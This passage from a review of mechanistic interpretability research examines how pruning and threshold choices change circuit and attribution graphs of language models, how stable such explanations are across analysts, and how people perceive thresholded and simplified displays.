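Here M is the amount of the model's original performance that the features restore. If A alone restores 0.05, B alone restores 0.30, and the pair restores 0.50, their synergy is 0.15. A feature with positive synergy across its sampled partners moves up the ranking and can replace another feature. Two features that back each other up have negative synergy, because the pair restores no more than either one alone. The software counts negative values as zero, so backing each other up does not raise their ranking.

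One of the rescued features in Llama responds to words beginning with J. The standard method ranked it slightly too low to keep, but it had positive synergy (about 0.16) with a later feature for given names. The model handled names such as "Jacob" better with both features than with either alone. The J feature had negative synergy (about −0.38) with a feature for "Jacob" itself, which suggests that the two overlap.

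The researchers compared the methods on sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which the model should complete with "Arthur". The table gives the error as KL divergence, which measures how far the reduced model's probabilities are from the original model's. Zero means the two sets are identical.

| Features kept per prompt | Llama, standard | Llama, synergy | Gemma, standard | Gemma, synergy |
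|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With 50 features, FAP-Synergy did about as well as the standard method did with 75, which leaves fewer descriptions to read or pay for. The gain had almost disappeared at 100 features, and at 200 the two methods scored the same to two decimal places. Chen and colleagues report that all their contribution-based rankings converge at 400 features and above. Their explanation is that a large enough set contains most of the important features under any reasonable ranking, so it hardly matters which features fall just inside the cutoff.

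The features beyond the 400th still matter. Doubling the number of features from 400 to 800 reduced Llama's error from 0.53 to 0.22. Dropping hundreds of features makes a large difference even though swapping one for its neighbor in the ranking makes little, as with the 40 small contributions to a refusal. Chen and colleagues consider graphs of 400 or more features too large for people to understand well, so on these tasks a graph small enough to read leaves out a good deal of what the model does.

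The synergy method also dropped a useful feature, which responds to the "and" between "Arthur" and "Ruby" and marks the two names as a pair. Both methods kept this feature when the graph had 100 features and dropped it at 50. The researchers describe this as a risk of aggressive pruning, because the smaller set may roughly preserve the answer while losing part of the grammar behind it.

Another remedy is to remove less in the first cut. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small, an older language model with 117 million parameters. Its graphs connect large components of the model, including attention heads, which move information between words. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand, so the graphs could be compared with it.

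That circuit includes S-inhibition heads, which stop other heads from selecting the subject of the sentence. In the example above, they would help prevent the model from answering "Ruby". Because these heads work through other heads, attribution gives them low individual scores. When attribution-based software removed about 94% of the edges, it failed to recover all of the S-inhibition heads.

Gu and colleagues used attribution only to make a first selection of edges, with a threshold low enough to keep weak ones. A slower method then searched those edges for a set that together reproduced the model's output. The final graph was just as sparse, but it included the four S-inhibition heads they were looking for. Its accuracy against the hand-made circuit was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for attribution alone and 0.77 for the slower method alone. The combined method took 1,579 seconds, while the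 slower method took 2,921 and attribution took 4.

The graphs were equally sparse, so the attribution method lost these heads because of how it ranked the edges rather than because of sparsity. The evidence comes from only one task and one small model, and the researchers had not yet optimized the first threshold. Still, a head's role in preventing a wrong answer resembles the kind of restraint that an overseer would want to see in a graph.

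### Clear graphs that are wrong

Searching for a set of parts that reproduces the output can miss parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 points to the right answer's score and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the score, but removing both leaves it the same. If the search penalizes larger graphs, it can discard both, and the resulting graph makes the model look simpler than it is.

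*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests whether the discarded parts matter in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It prunes graphs in two ways. The simpler method looks for the fewest parts that produce the right word when all the others are switched off. The stricter method uses adversarial sampling, in which a program searches for the most damaging way to switch the discarded parts partly or fully back on. The graph must still produce the right word, because the strength of the discarded parts shouldn't matter if they are irrelevant.

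The 6-part graph for "The princess lost her crown" came from the simpler way. For the same prompt, the stricter way kept 150 parts. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two graphs gave these probabilities:

| State of the discarded parts | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Set to random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Set by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

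The small graph is easy to understand. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. The same six parts also produce "her" for "The lady lost her crown". A reader who saw the diagram, the high probability and the successful test on a second prompt would have some reason to believe that the graph explained the prediction.

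The two paths seem to be real, since they correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the 150-part graph. But the rest of the model also contributes. According to the researchers, the six parts are enough to favor "her" but don't suppress the computations that would favor other words. The small graph's higher confidence (0.895, against 0.586 for the full model) is a warning sign, because pruning can raise the score by removing those competing computations.

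A follow-up test run on the graph alone can also mislead. In one experiment, the model had to predict the closing bracket in the prompt "< u , v >", and the stricter method kept 158 parts in its graph. The researchers removed the parts of this graph that carry the output of an early attention layer. With all the discarded parts switched off, the graph still gave the bracket a probability of about 1.000, which suggests that the attention layer was unnecessary. But when they removed the same parts from the full model, the probability fell from 0.547 to 0.015. An overseer who wants to confirm what a graph shows should test the removal in the full model, where the discarded parts can still respond.

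The adversarial test may be too strict in some cases, because an adversary can change the answer by combining noise from parts that normally do almost nothing. Even the 150-part graph dropped to 0.443 against a search of only four steps. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform and which inputs they care about. Failing the test is a good reason to doubt that the discarded parts are irrelevant, but a weaker reason to expect them to change the model's behavior in ordinary use.

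The researchers believe the problem affects many methods that search for a small working subgraph. Pruning by influence is less exposed to it. This method ignores signs and doesn't look for a set of nodes that gives the right answer, so it can't discard two parts just because they cancel. But it doesn't check whether the remaining nodes are enough to produce the output, and it can still discard many small contributions.

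A disagreement about weight-sparse models raises the same problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text has 12 nodes and 9 edges. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models.

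Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. When they instead ablated the circuit and left the other nodes intact, performance collapsed. They took this as evidence that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

A researcher who repeated the work in 2026, using short stories instead of code, also found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same pruning approach could find circuits for behavior that the model had never learned. For example, a circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", was smaller, with about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the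 pruned model but not in the original.

The most telling test used sentences with two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person named. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On new sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Yet many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. The result also varied with the random starting point of the search, so two people using the same settings could get different explanations of the same model.

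These results don't show that the original circuits were wrong. The replication switched discarded nodes off, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average activity. The researcher switched them off because this gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that using averages might have given more faithful ones. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to training models with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues had already written that their test was an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. This stricter test swaps in activity from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

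Both sides studied circuits for one narrow behavior at a time. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tests whether individual weights make sense across all the training data, since a part of a model can do different things on different inputs.

Gao and colleagues also have better evidence for one of their circuits than its size or score, because they used it to correctly predict how the model would fail on inputs outside the original task. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers therefore predicted that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model use only one. The model made both mistakes. This circuit may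 not be typical, though, because the researchers chose it partly for its apparent simplicity and cleaned it up by hand.

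## Re-analyses that change the settings and compare the graphs

An overseer usually sees one graph, made with one set of settings. Another analyst may choose different but equally reasonable settings and get a different graph of the same model, so whether an effect appears can depend on who did the analysis. Several studies have measured this difference by changing the settings for the same model and comparing the resulting graphs.

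Most of these re-analyses use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two graphs share by the number of distinct edges in the two together. Identical graphs score 1, and graphs with no edge in common score 0. Two graphs of 100 edges each that share 50 score 50/150, or about 0.33.

### Thousands of analyses of one behavior

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who based this documentation on circuits would file the same statement. Mahale studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Arthur and Ruby. The graphs have 32,491 possible edges between attention heads and other large components.

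Mahale varied seven settings and took every option from published work. Before the main analysis, Mahale registered the plan publicly, wrote one abstract for each possible outcome, and decided that the statements would count as unstable if more than 20% of pairs disagreed. The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven methods for scoring edges crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the results cover the remaining 7,561.

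A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement. The version for overseers names the part of the model where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its extent (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because variation in the language model's output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

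The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, compared with a maximum of about 89% if all nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These two contradict each other about which layers do the computation. The circuits also overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

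Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts agreed on one setting and still chose the others freely:

| Setting that analysts agree on | Options planned | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Way of switching off an edge | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of the altered prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
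| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric had the largest effect, but part of that effect may come from the analyses that were dropped because they yielded no circuit. One metric, comprehensiveness, yielded a circuit in all but 13 of 3,960 analyses, while another, sufficiency, did so in only 877. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for just over half of the final set.

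The metric had almost no effect on circuit size, which depended mainly on how the software switched off edges and where it got the altered prompts. A regulator who standardized the settings that most affect circuit size would therefore remove little of the disagreement between statements.

A statement that mentions a circuit's extent will naturally change with the circuit's size, so the comparison needs to control for size. When Mahale removed extent from the statement, leaving only the layers, 57.3% of pairs still disagreed. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges reduced this to 27.1%, still above the 20% criterion.

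About nine in ten of the same-size pairs in that average compare either two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. At 5,000 edges and above, every circuit led to the same statement. At 2,000 edges and below, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, depending on the size (these figures include extent in the statement). A 10,000-edge graph contains almost a third of the model's connections, too many for anyone to read. For graphs that a person might study, disagreement is therefore higher than the 27% average.

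However, the circuits aren't arbitrary. Pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for pairs of randomly chosen edge sets of the same size.

The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a repetition on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The statements are also much cruder than an analyst would write. Two circuits might share the most important attention head and still get different statements because their other edges lie in different layers.

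### Pruning the same attribution graph in different ways

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tested how much the node and edge thresholds of an attribution graph matter, using 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The software computes the graph once, prunes it with several pairs of thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain edge e) / (number of pruned graphs)

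An edge that appears in six of nine graphs scores 0.67. Edges that score 1 form the core, or consensus graph. Parekh calls edges that score at least 0.5 but below 1 "contingent" and those below 0.5 "noise". The extra steps add 5.5% to the computing time.

The choice of thresholds can make the consensus trivial. Suppose a strict setting keeps edges 1 and 2, a medium setting keeps edges 1 to 4, and a loose setting keeps edges 1 to 6. Each graph contains the stricter ones, so the edges common to all three are those of the strict graph, and the other two settings add nothing to the consensus.

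Parekh's three-setting analysis has this problem. It used node/edge thresholds of 0.6/0.95, 0.8/0.98, and 0.9/0.99. The middle pair is the usual default, and later work such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses it. For all 70 prompts, the consensus graph was identical to one of the three graphs.

Making one threshold stricter while loosening the other can produce two graphs that don't contain each other, so the edges they share form a new graph, the consensus. For example, thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keep few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, while thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 keep many nodes but drop more of the weak edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single pruned graph for only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

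The mean Jaccard index between these nine graphs was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two analysts who picked different graphs from the nine would typically share about a third of their combined edges. Their graphs could still be compatible, because a graph of 100 edges that lies entirely inside a graph of 300 also scores 0.33. Parekh chose the settings to produce different graphs, so analysts who stayed near the defaults might agree more.

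In Parekh's nested analysis, each stricter graph is contained in the looser ones. Of the edges that appeared in any of the three graphs, 2.5% appeared in all of them, and these 625 edges make up the strictest graph. Another 73% appeared only in the loosest graph. These percentages measure how fast a graph grows as the thresholds loosen, and they would be much the same if every analyst agreed on the ranking of the edges.

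The 625 core edges carried 78% of the attributed influence, which Parekh measures here by adding up absolute edge weights instead of whole paths. Adding another 35,725 edges raised the share to 96%. On average, a core edge carried about 250 times as much weight as an added edge.

This suggests that the edges that appear in some settings but not others are mostly weak, which would make the instability less worrying. In a larger test with 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived only one. Some difference is inevitable because the thresholds select edges by influence. The difference also doesn't show that the unstable edges are unimportant to the model's behavior.

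Parekh's tests of behavior only partly support the reply. In one, Parekh copied the activity of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes, and 34.2 for all nodes in any of the pruned graphs. The core matters, but the nodes outside it also contribute a good deal. In another test, the correlation between an edge's stability and its estimated ablation effect was only 0.29. Labeling unstable edges "noise" for an overseer is therefore risky, because they can still affect what the model does.

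The consensus also depends on which settings go into it. A different set of three gave a core of 887 edges instead of 625. Like *Explanation Multiplicity*, the study has a single author, and its models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The prompts were short and factual, on topics like capitals, arithmetic and trivia, so it's unclear how stable graphs would be for the longer and stranger prompts that matter in a safety evaluation.

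### Variation in the scores themselves

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) found that the edge scores used for thresholding vary a lot from one input to the next. When the researchers computed each edge's exact effect for each input in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. This variation makes thresholds more of a problem, because a threshold turns small changes in an average score into the presence or absence of an edge.

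To see how this affects circuits, the researchers used bootstrapping, building 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searching for a circuit in each. The Jaccard index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones changed the circuits less, with averages of about 0.80 and 0.79. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that swapping in equivalent examples can produce substantially different circuits, and proposes a method that guarantees stability against limited changes to the dataset.

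Changing the method had larger effects on some tasks. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the analysis gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, so this measure of quality gives no reason to prefer either one.

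The circuits varied less for subject-verb agreement, where every version had a Jaccard index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit. For sentences like the one about Arthur and Ruby, the pair of circuits with the least overlap shared only one edge. But both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so neither was a good explanation.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a deeper problem, non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data would not be enough to identify a single circuit. Some of the variation they measured might disappear with more examples or better approximations. They also note that the Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core while its other edges change.

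There is also some evidence of stability. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found highly consistent results when it repeated a search on Llama-3.2-1B from five random starting points. This fits with the last row of Mahale's table, where fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. The starting point did matter in the replication on weight-sparse models, so its effect varies between methods. An analyst who reruns the same software with a new random seed has tested only one source of disagreement, possibly a minor one.

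### Different edges, same computation

Two graphs with different edges might still describe the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers varied how common the words were, repeated each circuit search three times, and collected 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

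Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one word frequency improved performance on the other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, while adding random edges had very little effect. The circuits had looked specialized because those for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits for the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for different frequencies. When the researchers trained small models to use different components for two rules, the same tests correctly detected the difference, so the method can detect distinct mechanisms when they exist.

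This finding also matters for consensus graphs. The edges common to all five conditions (four word frequencies and a mixture) recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. When Makou and colleagues kept edges that appeared in at least three of the five, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model but the smallest. If several edges can do the same job, each search may pick a different one. A consensus graph that requires unanimity can then omit them all, even though every individual graph included one of them.

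Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but chance would produce most of this agreement. If two circuits are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on 58% of examples (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015.

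The reply is weaker than it looks, because many of these circuits hardly worked. The smallest were right on about 51% of examples, which is no better than guessing between two names, and a third of all the circuits had just 10 edges. Comparing two circuits that can't do the task won't reveal a shared mechanism for doing it. By contrast, the circuits of Makou and colleagues kept at least 80% of the original accuracy in all but the smallest model. The studies also changed different things. Mahale changed the method, while Makou and colleagues mostly kept it fixed and changed the words. They did try neighboring thresholds, which made circuits two to three times larger or smaller but hardly affected how well the edges transferred.

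Accurate circuits can also differ almost completely. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right name in every example but shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges. They deliberately penalized overlap, so ordinary changes of settings may not produce such a pair. Still, a component's absence from one accurate circuit gives an overseer poor evidence that the model doesn't use it, because another accurate circuit may include it.

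The accuracy reported with a graph can also depend on which connections the test keeps. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its nodes, including those the graph doesn't show. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the circuit's own connections. A reader who sees a high score under a small diagram may therefore credit the diagram with accuracy that depends on connections it doesn't show.

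### When a pruned graph changes the prediction

*PowerGraph* (2024) describes three ways to shrink the edge masks produced by graph neural network explainers and says there is no "good" size for an explanation. Suppose six edges have values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.45, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps two edges, a top-three rule keeps three, and removing a third of the edges leaves four.

A simple way to check these explanations is to run the model on the pruned graph alone and see whether its prediction changes. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* did this in 2021 with an artificial graph containing house-shaped groups of five nodes. The model had to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. With GNNExplainer, the prediction changed for 19% of the pruned graphs. For nodes at the top of a house, with the threshold set at 6, the figure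 was 66%.

Two other explainers changed the prediction in 18% and 39% of cases. The 39% was for CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction. Its graphs aren't designed to preserve the prediction on their own, so the figure is less of a criticism of this method.

The threshold also affected how much of each house the reader would see. For nodes at the top, raising it from 6 to 20 increased the share of the house's edges in the explanation from 65% to 98%. Researchers usually set this threshold from the known size of the pattern they planted in the data, which a user with real data wouldn't know. The 2021 study recommends checking whether the prediction changes for each pruned graph and, if it does, moving on to the next-best explanation. This would catch the worst cases with little extra work, but the six-part graph for "The princess lost her crown" would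 pass, since it also gives the right word.

The check requires deciding what it means to remove an edge, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares two options. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its three neighbors, and the edges carrying 3 and 6 are removed. If the software deletes those edges, the node has one neighbor left and the average is 9. If the software keeps the edges but sets their messages to zero, the node still divides by three and the average is 3. In models that add messages instead of averaging them, both options give 9.

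The researchers ranked edges by importance using each option, then tested both rankings under both options. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking beat the other under the option that had produced it. A researcher can therefore make an explainer look better by testing it with the same option used to build it. The theory predicted no difference between the options for models that add messages up, and in nine such models the two agreed almost exactly.

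In a related test, *GInX-Eval* (2023) removed 90% of the edges from the MUTAG dataset and trained the model further. Deleting the edges lowered accuracy by 28%, while setting their weights to zero lowered it by only 10%, apparently because the model could still learn from where the edges had been.

Di Mauro and colleagues argue that the choice between deleting an edge and blocking its message depends on the question. Deleting the edge suits questions about what would happen if two things were unconnected, while blocking its message suits questions about what the connection transmits. They advise researchers to report which option they used, and to try both when the question doesn't determine the choice. They also ran GNNExplainer repeatedly on the same graphs and often got rankings that were only weakly correlated, so some of the variation is unrelated to how removal is defined.

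### Checklists for circuit claims

These studies compared edges, predictions and computed statements. None asked people to read a graph, so the comparisons may be poor guides to human judgment. A reader could draw the same conclusion from two graphs with a Jaccard index of only 0.33 if their main paths and labels match. Even at an index of 0.95, a single missing edge could reverse the reader's conclusion if it comes from a feature for "this is a test".

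Still, several researchers want authors to disclose their choices so that readers can at least take them into account. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims about a model should state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Of the ten papers they examined, none had a section on these assumptions and only three had even a partial sensitivity analysis. They picked the papers by hand and one person rated them, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

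In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting thresholds, ablation settings, data and code in enough detail for an auditor to recompute the results. They also built a tool that uses a language model to check a circuit claim against ten items, such as whether the circuit was tested on new data. A sample explanation passed eight items but failed the two that called for trying several random starting points and checking what happens when two edges tie during pruning.

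None of the checklist's ten items covers changing the metric or the threshold. In Mahale's study, agreeing on the random sample reduced disagreement by 0.1 percentage points, while agreeing on the metric reduced it by almost 14. A claim could therefore pass the whole checklist and still depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The tool also checks only whether the text contains evidence, not whether that evidence is sound. Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

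Numerical standards would be harder to satisfy with words alone. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was 0.56. Mahale proposes that anyone who files a circuit-based statement should list the settings a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report what share of the analyses supports the most common statement. The loosest standard Mahale considered requires a share of 80%, and the share in the study was 41.1%.

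This proposal spares the regulator from deciding which setting is right. But the company that files the statement also draws up the list, and it could raise the agreement by leaving out an option that would lower it. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the list in advance. Neither approach would catch an omission that all the analyses share. If the tool turned a safety-relevant step into an error node, all the analysts could miss it and still agree perfectly.

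## Experiments on reading thresholded and simplified displays

Readers may get the same impression from two graphs that share few edges, and the way a graph is drawn may change the impression it gives. To test this, researchers have to show people displays and record what they see. Most such experiments used saliency maps, ordinary charts or other kinds of graph rather than attribution graphs, so it matters exactly what participants had to do in each one.

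### Masks, contours and heatmaps

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) presented the same saliency maps in three forms. A mask marks only the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold, much as a pruned graph keeps only the stronger effects. A contour plot draws five lines, each connecting points of equal value. A heatmap colors each pixel by its value, from dark for low values to yellow for high ones.

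The 90 participants were college students and people recruited online. Each saw only one of the three forms and completed 60 trials. On each trial, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined, along with nine versions of its saliency map that differed in settings such as the threshold. They selected every version that captured the object faithfully, or none. A good version had to cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. The number of versions selected, from zero to nine, measured acceptance.

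The researchers picked maps that fit their objects imperfectly, because they expected the form to matter little when a fit was obviously good or bad. They measured true alignment with the Jaccard index, the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels. A map that marks all of them and 300 others scores 100/400, or 0.25. A map that marks only 25 pixels, all on the object, also scores 0.25, although it covers too little instead of too much.

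Acceptance rose with true alignment for all three forms, but faster for contours (slope 8.53) and heatmaps (7.96) than for masks (4.36). For each 0.1 increase in alignment, participants accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heatmap and about 0.4 more of a mask. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, although participants reported somewhat more mental effort with contours.

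Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra information in the shading. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, apparently ignoring dim patches around the bear and tolerating a dark band across its waist. Another participant saw the same saliency map as masks, which cut the bear into two pieces, and accepted three.

Part of this difference may come from how it was measured. As its threshold rises, a mask can shrink from nearly the whole picture to a few pixels, whereas a contour plot always keeps its innermost lines. Even someone who judges each mask correctly may therefore accept fewer of the nine. This is still a drawback of masks, because a reader usually sees only one version, and whether it looks right depends heavily on a threshold someone else chose.

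When a map covered too much, people accepted it most often at high thresholds, which shrink the marked region, and when it covered too little, they accepted it most often at low thresholds, which enlarge the region. A designer can therefore make a poor map look like a good fit without changing the model. The researchers built a prototype that predicts how likely people are to accept each setting. They intend it to help designers anticipate reactions and stress that it doesn't identify a correct setting. But the same predictions would help someone find the most convincing setting.

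Participants were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much, accepting an average of 3.59 of the nine versions of such a map, compared with 2.41 for a map that covered too little. Tolerance of excess coverage was greatest for contours (4.24) and heatmaps (3.90) and much lower for masks (2.63). Shading therefore made people more lenient toward maps that extended well outside the object, as well as more responsive to true alignment.

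People objected when part of an object was missing, which is somewhat encouraging, but they could see the whole object in the photograph. Readers of a pruned graph cannot see what was removed, so disliking omissions does little to protect them.

Participants also tended to prefer nearly binary maps, whose values are mostly either high or low, but the evidence is mixed. In an analysis of how many versions of a map people accepted, the overall effect was small compared with its uncertainty, and it was clearest for maps that covered too much. A second analysis, which predicted each yes or no answer separately, found a clear effect for both masks and contours. The researchers point out that a nearly binary map looks much the same at every setting, so a person who accepts one version has reason to accept the others. The result may therefore reflect the similarity between versions more than a preference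 for nearly binary maps.

The experiment measured how people perceive a saliency map, not how they judge a model. Zhao and colleagues describe three steps in using a map: looking at the picture and the map, assessing whether they match, and deciding something about the model. Their participants stopped after the second step. The researchers had computed maps for each of the model's five most likely labels, so a map could explain a label unrelated to the outlined object. In their example, a model predicts "grass" while its map falls mainly on a beagle. Someone who correctly sees that the map matches the dog could wrongly conclude that the model predicted "beagle". Perceiving the map more accurately would not prevent this mistake and could encourage it.

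### Merged data and suggestive labels

Merging, like removing weak effects, simplifies a display. Experiments with ordinary charts suggest that merging can also make a relationship look stronger.

In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) studied how people mistake correlation for causation. They generated 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and presented them as a two-bar graph, a line graph, a scatter plot or a short text. They also varied the labels, so the same data appeared to link breakfast with grades, smoking with lung cancer, spending on sports tickets with fitness, or the use of Internet Explorer with homicide. The 136 participants rated how much they agreed with a statement of correlation and a statement of cause, such as "If students were to eat breakfast more often, they would have higher GPA."

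On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with the causal statement averaged 76.6 for bar graphs, 71.3 for text, 68.4 for line graphs and 67.3 for scatter plots. Agreement with the correlation statement hardly varied between formats. The conclusions participants wrote were also more often causal for text (39%) and bar graphs (34%) than for scatter plots (21%) and line graphs (18%). The bar graph and the text both split the data into two groups and gave an average for each, so the researchers suspected that grouping was responsible for the difference.

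In one experiment, 129 people viewed charts with abstract labels such as X and Y. Each chart sorted the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups and showed the group averages as bars, lines or dots.

| Number of groups | Agreement with causal statement | Agreement with correlation statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.8 | 92.3 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| 16 | 63.7 | 69.8 |

Going from 16 groups to 2 raised the causal ratings by about 21 points and the correlation ratings by slightly more. The gap between the two stayed between 6 and 10 points. Grouping seems to have made the relationship look stronger overall, and these figures give less evidence of a specifically causal illusion. The relationship looks stronger because averaging removes scatter, so the averages really do line up more neatly than the individual points.

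The effect of grouping also depended on the type of mark. For lines, causal ratings fell from 94.4 to 84.9 to 54.1 as the number of groups rose. Ratings for dots did not change significantly, and ratings for bars were highest with eight groups rather than two. When a third experiment plotted the data without any grouping, bars received the lowest causal ratings of the three mark types. The bar graph's higher causal ratings in the first experiment may therefore be specific to charts with two bars. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people associate these charts with controlled experiments, and two participants mentioned experiments, although the instructions said the data came from a survey.

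A supernode also combines several features into one box, and its edge weights are averages. If the effect carries over, readers will think the connection between two boxes is stronger and more uniform than the connections between the features inside them. The causal part of the illusion transfers less directly, because an edge in an attribution graph already represents a claimed effect inside the model. Reading it causally isn't a mistake in the way it is for breakfast and grades.

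In the first experiment, the plausibility of the causal claim accounted for about 27% of the variance not explained by other factors, while the form of the display accounted for about 3%. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of such prior beliefs more closely. They used nine scatterplots for which ten pilot participants had split evenly on whether the main pattern was a trend or a set of clusters. They then put different pairs of labels on the same dots. Some pairs, such as study time and grades, suggested an obvious causal link, while others, such as the journey to school and grades, did not.

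Sixty people described the plots online. When at least one pair of variables had an obvious causal link, 34% of their answers used causal wording and 89% named the trend as the main pattern. When no pair had such a link, under 3% used causal wording and 31% named the trend. The rest mentioned clusters, outliers or the range of the data, and 42% of the answers expressed uncertainty.

Ten more people, all familiar with statistical graphs, explained their reasoning aloud in person. They tended to accept patterns that fitted their beliefs, adding what they already knew, and to explain away patterns that conflicted with them, for example by suggesting that data were missing or that an unseen variable was responsible.

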